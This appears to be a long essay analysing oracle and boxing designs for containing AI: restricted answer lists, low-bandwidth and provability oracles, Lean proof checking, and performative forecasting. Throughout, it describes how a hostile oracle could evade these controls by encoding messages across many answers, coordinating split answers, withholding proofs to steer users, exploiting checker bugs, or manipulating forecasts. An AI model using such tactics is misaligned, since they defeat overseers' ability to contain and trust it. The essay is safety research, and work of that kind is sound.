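Reading more of a model takes more resources. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that some research groups cannot afford to have language models rigorously evaluate the growing number of features. Detectors trained on labelled examples tend to work better, but they can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled. The chess study was limited by the time of world champions, who could manage only four puzzles per concept at each stage. Olah thought a network could be completely translated into readable code, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines.

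When a model can use language, asking it questions takes far less effort than studying its internals, and language models already do a great deal of useful work through text alone. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model could teach people its own concepts in conversation, with examples and quizzes. But *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that a model's stated reasons need not reflect what drives its behaviour. Asking also lets the model choose what to tell people, which studying its internals does not. AlphaZero and Pleiades cannot explain themselves in words, so there are fewer alternatives to studying the internals of models like these.

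The proposal for teaching by conversation includes a partial check on honesty. After the lesson, the person predicts how the model will classify new examples, and the researchers compare those predictions with what the model computes. If a chess player can reliably tell which new positions contain the model's concept, the lesson conveyed that concept accurately, regardless of why the model taught it. The check does not show that the concept accurately describes the world, or that the model taught the most important concept it had learned.

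## Yes-or-no answers and short lists

The next step up from a system with no output channel is an oracle that has to pick each answer from a short list. *Thinking inside the box* considers limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Without "undetermined", the oracle would have to guess whenever a question had no clear answer, and the reader could not tell those guesses from its other answers.

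Adding "undetermined" as a third option widens the channel somewhat, since twenty answers can now convey about 3.5 billion different messages instead of about a million. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also object that even a run of "undetermined" can steer research. Suppose a laboratory asks about six ways of building a better battery, and gets "undetermined" to every question about one of them. It will probably put its money into the other five. The laboratory cannot tell whether the oracle doesn't know the answers or is steering it away from the best design. If the oracle had falsely answered "no", somebody might have proved it wrong later.

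### Questions that people could answer themselves

Yampolskiy proposed restricting the questions too, so that people ask only "safe questions", which a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist asks the AI which to try first. The scientist could have found the answer unaided, and the reply fits into one bit, which makes it hard to hide a further message in it. A group of experts could review each question beforehand.

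If exactly one of the treatments works, a scientist who tosses a coin to choose which to test first gets the cure after three years half the time and after six years otherwise, or 4.5 years on average. An honest and well-informed oracle reduces this to three years, and a hostile one raises it to six, so the possible gain and loss are both a year and a half.

Yampolskiy concludes that the AI's help can only speed up progress, not change the outcome. That seems too generous, since a wrong answer would cause a delay in which people with cancer would die. The delay is limited, though, because the scientist tests the chosen treatment before giving it to patients, and tries the other if it fails. Without that testing, a one-bit answer could kill people directly.

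The requirement that both answers be equally likely also matters. If the scientist already gives one treatment a 70 percent chance, trying it first takes 3.9 years on average. An honest oracle would then save 0.9 years, while a hostile one would add 2.1.

The usual difficulty is that few valuable questions can be answered with a yes or no or a choice from a short list. One critic could not see how to write such a question for any non-trivial case. Researchers seldom have exactly two options left, and they would most like to ask a superintelligence the questions they cannot answer themselves. The same critic asked how the protocol would stop a superintelligence from making people want to relax the rules bit by bit. It might not even need to manipulate anyone, because users would have a good reason to ask for longer answers from an oracle that had been right a hundred times in a row.

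### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, dropped the requirement that people could answer the question themselves. They make the worst-case assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one possible output, e, would lead to its escape. An oracle that could output anything would choose e, but a low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list that its developers have already checked, and e is not on it.

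Developers can write L by hand. If they want more general answers, they can estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow every message shorter than that. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K, and K probably varies between readers. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, an online essay, argues that a message that could persuade people in general is likely to be longer than one tailored to a particular person. It therefore recommends giving the system as little information as possible about its operators.

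The list defines part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. Suppose L is a list of companies, and the developers want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward for naming company o could be:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the company's rank at the end of the week, with 1 for the best. With 1,000 companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best, 0 for the worst, and about 0.5 for the one in 500th place. The developers do not have to explain the formula, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they want.

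They can therefore ask questions that have no clear right answer, such as which research project to fund. They fund the project that the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out, a judgement that can be entirely subjective. The random project serves as a comparison but requires a second grant. The oracle still gets the most reward for naming the project that will look best to the judges, which may not be the best project.

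People also act on the answer before they score it, so the answer can change the result. Suppose the reward is the percentage by which the named company's shares rise. Without an answer from the oracle, company A would rise by 10 percent and company B by 8. If investors buy whichever company the oracle names, and this adds one percentage point to either, A is still the better answer, at 11 against 9. But if B is a small company whose price jumps by an extra 15 points when it is named, naming B earns 23 and naming A earns 11. The oracle therefore names B, whose shares outperform A's only because the oracle named it.

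Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if this does not happen. The list includes a blank answer, ∅, which means that the oracle says nothing. The condition is that the same answer o′ comes out best on both sides:

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

The left side is the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the answer with the highest expected reward without that assumption. For questions that meet this condition, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when no person reads its answer. The question of which town an earthquake will hit next meets the condition, because naming a town does not cause an earthquake there. The worst questions are ones where the oracle can make an unlikely event likely by predicting it.

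### Keeping the oracle to one answer at a time

The reward also has to be episodic, so that the oracle gains nothing from events after the current question. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together bring about its release.

Scoring each answer separately removes the incentive to do this, but the trained system may not follow the incentive. In the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which invited questions for oracles, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to inferring that a model won't manipulate people from the fact that manipulation earns it no reward. In Christiano's view, whether it does depends on which model the training process actually finds. Hubinger gave the example of a system that cares only about its own reward and one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies, which would be nearly impossible to tell apart by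 testing them on training questions.

Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined a stricter version proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. The oracle answers one yes-or-no question, and its operators then reset it. Häggström concluded that the oracle might still be able, in principle, to smuggle out a dangerous message, but that it was unclear whether this could work in practice. A reset erases the oracle's memory but leaves its aims unchanged, so a fresh copy might arrive at the same plan and continue it, if it could tell how far the earlier copies had got.

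The safety of short answers depends heavily on whether the oracle can hide its dishonesty. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes practising with chess oracles, some trained to help a player and others trained to make the player lose through deceptively bad advice. The player would not know which kind was giving the advice. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so a recommended move carries only about five bits of information. Many bad moves do not lose the game at once, so a deceptive oracle can do its damage gradually.

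### Two safe halves of an unsafe message

Combining short messages from several oracles may not be safe, even if each message is safe on its own. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, developers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would then have only 32 possible answers, all of which the developers consider safe. But together the oracles can send 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and nobody has established that all of those are safe.

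Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 possible messages would lead people to release both oracles. Neither oracle can send it alone, but if the developers cannot score either half until they have both, each oracle does best by sending its half of that message. The oracles don't have to communicate if each can work out the message and expects the other to do the same.

The remedy is to check the first five bits of the answer, reward the oracle that gave them, and shut it down before running the second oracle. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from a later escape, so its best choice is to give the correct bits. The second oracle can only complete a message that begins with those bits. If the dangerous message has nothing to do with the question, the chance that it begins the same way is 1 in 32.

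Some questions are much easier to split like this than others. An electrician looking for a fault in a tower with 32 floors, and 32 rooms on each, can ask for the floor, disconnect it, and see whether the main breaker stops tripping before asking for the room. But a laboratory looking for a cure among 1,024 compounds on 32 shelves may have to test every compound on the shelf the oracle names to check that answer. By then it has found the cure and does not need the other oracle.

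### Rebuilding a text from yes-or-no answers

Enough yes-or-no answers can spell out any text, because a computer stores text as a string of bits. A user can ask whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 questions, or under seven hours at one question per second. Some critics conclude that an oracle could answer honestly until people trusted it completely, and then lead them through a harmful procedure one bit at a time.

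People choose the questions, so a laboratory could easily forbid asking for the bits of an unknown program, which nobody does by accident. Such a ban works well against a scheming oracle but badly against misuse, since a malicious user who wants a harmful program would ask for exactly those bits.

People also don't fully control the questions, because they usually choose each one based on the last answer. A programmer looking for a bug in a million lines of code can ask whether it is in the first half, keep halving what remains, and reach a single line after twenty questions. Writing all the questions in advance would prevent the answers from influencing them. The programmer could still find the bug in twenty questions, by asking for each binary digit of the line number. In other cases, a fixed list would stop people from following up a surprising answer. It also wouldn't shorten the total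 message.

### What people would ask

Armstrong offered $1,000 in the contest for questions that would get useful information out of an oracle without increasing the risk. Of this, $350 was for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle. Entrants had to decide how long an episode would last and how to calculate the reward by the end of it. The entries included these:

| Entry | Allowed answers | How people would score the answer |
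| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan criticism (William_S) | Lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan for an aligned AI | Researchers pursue the oracle's choice and a random one, then judge which was more useful |
| Crime prediction (Wei Dai) | Any location on Earth, with a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history | Investigators search, and the reward depends on how serious a crime they find |
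| Bug finder (Wei Dai) | Places in a program, each with a type of bug | Experts look for that bug and rate its seriousness |
| Evacuation (Wei Dai) | Sets of neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster | People compare the costs and benefits of the evacuation afterwards |
| Overlooked comment (Wei Dai) | Every comment on an online forum | Judges rate it among random comments, and the reward is the gap between their rating and its actual score |
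| New material (James Miller) | Up to seven elements or compounds, with percentages | Developers try to make a patentable material and auction the rights |

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, and split the low-bandwidth prize between an entry on crime prediction and one on plan criticism. There he explained what was good about the best counterfactual entries but gave no reasons for choosing these two. During the contest, he had described the ideal entry as one with huge benefits and complete safety under minimal assumptions, and expected real entries to make trade-offs among these.

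Both winners fit the theory well. Naming a place does not put evidence of a crime there, and people can check either answer by following it up. A useless line of criticism wastes some of the researchers' time, but a useless search is worse because it also intrudes on whoever lives at the address.

Some of these lists are long. If the crime oracle can name any ten-metre square on the Earth's surface, its answer carries about 42 bits before it specifies where in the square to look. For the new material, there are more than 50 billion ways to choose seven of the 118 known elements, and the choice of percentages multiplies that further. One reader predicted that an oracle would win the auction by inventing something so dangerous that governments would bid against each other to keep it out of other hands. Checking the ingredients one at a time would not reveal the danger.

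Wei Dai's most general entry was to have people list possible actions and ask the oracle which would have the best consequences. Judges would score the results later. A reader posting as cousin_it pointed out that if one of the actions would stop a hostile AI that was about to emerge, the oracle would recommend a different one, because the hostile AI could then take over the scoring and give the oracle the maximum reward. Shortening the list to two actions would not fix this, but scoring the answer before the hostile AI could influence the score might.

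### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A medical AI now works from a short list with real patients. Utah has approved a system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review). The app photographs the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates a severity score, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

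For everyone else, the system can select only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how a physician's review loosens over the one-year pilot:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
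- From then on, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The list prevents the system from prescribing an opioid, a tablet or an invented treatment, even if a patient tries to trick it, which is a realistic concern. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions from a list of 190 drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the list leaves out painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs.

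About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately attacked the system, but hard stops prevented it from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. A licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request, so this record provides little evidence of how safe the list would be without a practitioner.

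Limiting the system to a list of acne treatments does not ensure that it picks the right one. A cream that suits most people may be wrong for a patient who is allergic to it. If the patient's rash is not acne, every treatment on the list may be wrong, and the system has to recognize that the only good answer is to send the patient to a doctor. A patient can also enter a false medical history.

Nolla Health reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, which leaves disagreement in up to 4 of every 100. Some of those disagreements will be matters of preference, and creams for mild acne seldom do serious harm. The reviews will catch common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61 percent chance that none of 500 patients will be seriously harmed.

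The pilot's safety depends mainly on how mild the treatments are. A list of a thousand mild creams would be safer than a list of two drugs, one of which could kill. If the list had 16 treatments, each prescription would carry four bits and 500 patients would receive 2,000 bits in total, far too many for the 2^k bound to guarantee safety. But that total is a poor measure of the danger, because the patients do not combine their prescriptions into one message.

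The system cannot add to its own list, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla Health to the services in its written proposal, and all parties must sign any change. The company's terms of service cannot disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. But the state cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

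People can still widen the list or approve new ones. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law scholar Michelle Mello considers most of the 190 drugs in the Doctronic pilot low risk, but warns that approving one use of AI in health care quickly leads to a much larger role than people first envisioned. By then, Utah had also allowed another company's AI to renew some psychiatric medications. Within a year of the first renewals, the state had expanded to first prescriptions. There is no sign that any AI system pushed for this. Officials and companies had ordinary reasons, such as shorter waits for patients who live far from a doctor.

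## Answers read only by a proof checker

When an oracle can only choose from a short list of answers, people can't tell whether a bare "yes" is true. Another design requires the AI to prove its answer. People write down a mathematical statement, and the AI tries to prove it in a formal language with fixed rules for each step. The proof goes only to a verifier, a simple program that checks whether an answer meets a formal specification. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and discards the proof either way.

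The proof checker outputs one bit, as a yes-or-no oracle does, but the AI has much less control over it. An oracle can answer "yes" to anything, while a proof checker that works correctly can output 1 only if the statement has a valid proof. No person sees any persuasive text the AI puts into the proof.

### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky arrives at this design through a dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard list of axioms on which mathematicians can build most of mathematics.

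The character Alice proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it will be only as safe as its developers' ability to give it that goal and no other, and that the restriction makes it less useful. He wants an AI that can bring about a "pivotal achievement", such as protecting the world from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a while. An oracle that is slightly safer than a genie but much less able to do this would be the worse choice. An oracle that simply writes the code for a genie would be as useful as the genie, but no easier to build safely.

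Alice then proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to send answers to Earth. Bob points out that the currents in the AI's transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice limits the answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives. Those bits could tell people which of two policies would better avert the danger from AI. Bob objects that the AI could choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI later, because the two AIs might coordinate without communicating.

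Alice finally suggests that the AI output only proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF. A verifier would read the proofs, output 0 or 1, and then be destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but says the AI is now useless.

Alice gives the example of asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable in ZF. Bob replies that MIRI's work does not depend on the hypothesis. Its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want, and when they do, they have never spent more than about a week wondering whether it was true. He says some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if the oracle had always been available, but MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month. Alice asks whether the AI could also suggest theorems. Bob fears that letting it choose them would give it a rich output channel again, and that a framework it proposed for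 building AI could hide a deadly trick.

Yudkowsky sees the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators, but that carries information important enough to change the course of larger events. By that standard, an oracle could be useless even if it transformed number theory.

### Solutions that are easy to check

Other things besides proofs are hard to find and easy to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a certificate, which is a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

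Suppose a delivery firm asks whether a van can leave its depot in one of 30 towns, visit the other 29 and return within 1,000 kilometres. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips, but checking a proposed route takes only about 30 additions. The AI sends a route to the verifier, which outputs 1 if the route includes every town and is short enough.

Many valuable problems have answers that a proof checker can verify, such as writing a program and proving that it meets its specification. Finding an input that crashes someone else's software and recovering a secret encryption key are also problems of this kind, so the oracle would be useful to a malicious user too.

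People learn much less from a 0 than from a 1. There may be no route that short, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld one it found. With a theorem, people can separately ask for a proof of the negation, but nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate that no such route exists.

### Questioning the prover

Interactive proofs can fill this gap. The AI acts as the prover and exchanges messages with a verifier, which makes random choices the prover cannot see.

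Suppose an engineer wants to know whether two wiring diagrams, each with 100 junctions, are the same diagram with the junctions numbered differently. If they are, a list of matching junctions is a certificate. To establish that they are different, the verifier tosses a coin to pick one diagram, renumbers its junctions at random, and asks the prover which diagram it picked. If the diagrams differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered version could equally well have come from either, so the prover has to guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

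In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that interactive proofs can handle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes much harder problems. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, when the board can be any size. A written winning strategy would need a reply to every move the opponent might make, so it could be far too long to check.

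The protocol turns the question into a claim about the result of an enormous calculation with a polynomial in many variables. It then removes one variable at a time:

1. The prover sends a short polynomial in one variable that summarizes the rest of the calculation.
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial agrees with the prover's previous claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number for the variable. The polynomial's value there becomes the next claim.
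4. When no variables remain, the verifier works out the last value itself and compares.

A prover that starts with a false claim has to send a false polynomial to support it. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks one of q numbers at random in each round, the chance that the false polynomial matches the true one there is at most d/q. With a degree of 10, a trillion numbers to pick from and 1,000 rounds, the chance of deceiving the verifier is at most 1,000 × 10/10¹², or one in 100 million.

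Following the protocol may be much harder for the AI than finding the answer. Shamir's proof guarantees only that a prover able to solve PSPACE problems can work out the replies. An AI might see that a Hex position is winning and still be unable to answer the verifier's questions.

### Answers that leave the AI no choice

The delivery firm would probably want the route itself, not just confirmation that it exists. But if about a million routes are short enough, the AI can convey 20 bits of information by choosing which one to give.

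The firm can remove that choice by asking for the route that comes first in dictionary order. It numbers the towns, writes each route as a list of numbers, and accepts only the earliest list that qualifies. If solutions vary in length, it can ask for the shortest and use dictionary order to break ties. The verifier must then confirm that no earlier solution exists. An interactive proof can establish this because the question is in PSPACE.

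People can also build up the answer from one-bit questions. They ask whether any qualifying route starts with towns 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, and so on until they get a yes, and move on to the next town. As long as the AI cooperates, the question fixes every answer in advance, which is not the case with an ordinary yes-or-no oracle.

Bandwidth is therefore a poor measure of the AI's influence. A unique answer may be 24,000 bits long, but the AI can choose only whether it comes out. By the coin-toss bound, the AI can make any event at most twice as likely as it would be if a coin toss decided whether to release the answer.

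The answer may still be dangerous, even without malice on the AI's part. If a laboratory asks for the first molecule in dictionary order that blocks a certain enzyme, that molecule could be a poison that the specification failed to exclude.

All this assumes that the verifier's output is the only route out of the box. Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposed securing the other routes with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Signals leaking from the hardware would be meaningless without the key, and the key holder would decrypt only an output that had passed an automatic check. Christiano wanted the check to certify that the output was itself a friendly AI, which nobody knows how to do. Computing on encrypted data is also extremely slow.

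### Withholding an answer

An AI may withhold a proof it could give, which can steer its users much as a run of "undetermined" answers can. If engineers are considering several designs for a power-grid controller and the AI proves only one of them stable, they will probably build that one, even if the AI chose it for a flaw that has nothing to do with stability.

Over many questions, the AI can encode a message in its pattern of successes and failures, up to 1,000 bits for a thousand questions. If the users abandon the series at the first failure, the AI can choose only when to fail, if at all, which gives 1,001 possibilities, or just under 10 bits. But a single unintended failure would then also end the project.

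Another remedy is to give the same questions to several AIs and stop using any that fail on problems they ought to solve. This requires knowing roughly how hard the problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that shortly before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, forecasters expected one in about 2035. If an AI had withheld that proof in October, hardly anybody would have been suspicious. Several AIs might also withhold the same answer if each could predict that the others would.

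Before running the AI, people could instead decide what they will ask after every possible success or failure, and examine where each sequence of questions leads. To do this for a large research project, they would already need to know most of the plan.

The AI may also control when its answer arrives. To fix this, the verifier holds back its result until a fixed deadline and treats a late proof as a failure.

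### False proofs and misstated theorems

Formal proofs used to take people years to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, the language and proof-checking program most popular with mathematicians. Nobody will read all of it, so people have to rely on the checker.

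Lean's checker is a small program called the kernel, and it has had bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. An unrelated bug let it also pass a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

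Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, doubts its value because Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel let through. De Moura, who created Lean, replied in effect that fooling both programs had required two different bugs. A search with a cybersecurity AI then found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for running both, although the mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from false proofs that anyone had relied on.

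Lean now comes with a proof checker called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof that everything con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still introduce an error, so Lean also includes con-ron, a version written in another programming language. The same compiler error is unlikely to affect both.

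*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building these checkers. Breitner reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This reassures mathematicians who use today's models, but a provability oracle is meant to contain an AI that would exploit any bug it could find, and such a bug might do worse than produce a false 1. Lean source files can run code while the computer processes them, so the verifier should receive only an inert list of proof steps.

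Even a perfect verifier doesn't help if people give it the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI could prove it false, and a careless user would take the verifier's output of 1 to mean that Fermat was wrong.

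An expert would notice that mistake, but some statements are much longer. One AI-written library needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

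Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine a related problem, in which an AI changes the meaning of a written proof while translating it into Lean. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the written one. A provability oracle has no written proof to mistranslate, but people still have to translate their question correctly.

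### Uses for a bare certificate

A 1 from the proof checker is useful by itself when people already have something, such as a program, and only want to know whether it works. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once programmers have correctly stated what a program must do, they seldom need to read the proof that the program does it. Such proofs used to take too much work to write. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program.

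Suppose a manufacturer writes the software for an infusion pump and asks an AI to prove that the pump can never give a double dose. The AI contributes only a 1, which means the proof checker accepted its proof, so the AI can't hide anything in the pump's code. Programmers who change the software later would need a new proof, but they could ask the AI for one.

Sarma and Hay suggested that mathematical oracles could also prove that parts of an AI system work correctly. This is closer to the kind of use Bob had in mind, but it covers only properties that someone can state formally, and nobody has a formal definition of a safe AI.

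### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's own example. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Because the zeta function encodes the prime numbers, this limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude and published only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

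*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, appeared a day later. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully examined. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in it. Mathematicians therefore had a reliable 1, roughly what the provability oracle would have given them, before anyone understood the proof.

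That 1 was very valuable. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and that they no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. Combined with earlier Lean work, the proof also implies Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. The same release includes a proof of a generalized hypothesis about primes in regularly spaced sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

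It did not give mathematicians an explanation. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument, and that a prose draft had passed 250,000 pages. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day. Tao expected understanding it to take some time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

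Mathematicians could start on this work only because they had the text of the proof, which a provability oracle would have destroyed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an unfinished 265-page guide, written with several AI models, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements it does not yet prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and it passed the same kinds of checks.

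Asking for the shortest proof, and the first in dictionary order if several tied, would in theory have let the text out without giving the AI a choice. The rewrite shows how impractical this would have been, because Claude's first proof was nowhere near the shortest. The AI would have had to find the shortest proof and also prove to the verifier that no shorter one existed.

The proof did not solve Bob's problem either. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who was alarmed because he thought the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Even a sealed oracle would have warned people of much of this, because a 1 for the Riemann hypothesis would have shown how capable the AI inside was.

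Claude, however, did not work in a sealed box. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting by Quanta Magazine that the proof took months of repeated work with the model under Alpöge's expert guidance. The two exchanged ideas throughout in ordinary text. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A sealed system could probably prove many such theorems already, but the Riemann hypothesis work does not show that Claude could have found the proof alone.

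## Answers scored only when nobody reads them

A provability oracle never shows people the AI's text. Other designs let people read answers of any length, but arrange the rewards so that the AI gains nothing from how its readers affect the world. The problem they address is easiest to see with forecasts, because people act on them.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. In his invented example, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), customers wrongly think a sound bank will fail, so they withdraw their money and it fails. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* also covers the opposite case, in which making a forecast reduces the chance that it comes true.

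Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built only to predict accurately and its makers' growing worry that its predictions will steer events. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable, which can be dangerous even if no forecast comes exactly true.

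Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how this affects the usual way of rewarding forecasters. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score for reporting what they believe. One example is the quadratic rule:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities given)

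A forecaster who believes that a bank run has a 10 percent chance expects to score 0.82 by saying so, and only 0.80 by saying that a run is impossible. But this assumes that the forecast does not affect the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability becomes:

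f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are fixed points, meaning that they are accurate once published, because the last term is then zero. The AI can expect to score 0.82 by announcing 10 percent. But if it announces that a run is certain, the real probability rises to 94.6 percent and the AI's expected score rises to 0.892, the highest available. The AI therefore does best by causing the run with a slightly inaccurate forecast.

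A better scoring rule does not eliminate the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any rule under which honesty is normally the only best policy, there are situations where exactly one forecast would be accurate but a different one scores higher. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a special rule can make the error as small as developers like, but the rewards for accuracy must then vary enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

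Developers can train an AI without rewarding it for its influence. They train it to match the latest result as if its own forecast had played no part, publish the new forecast, and repeat. In the bank example, an AI that first announces 50 percent will gradually move down to 10 percent, while one that starts at 70 percent will move up to 90. Both end up accurate, and neither chooses its final forecast for the reward, but in the second case the bank will probably still suffer a run.

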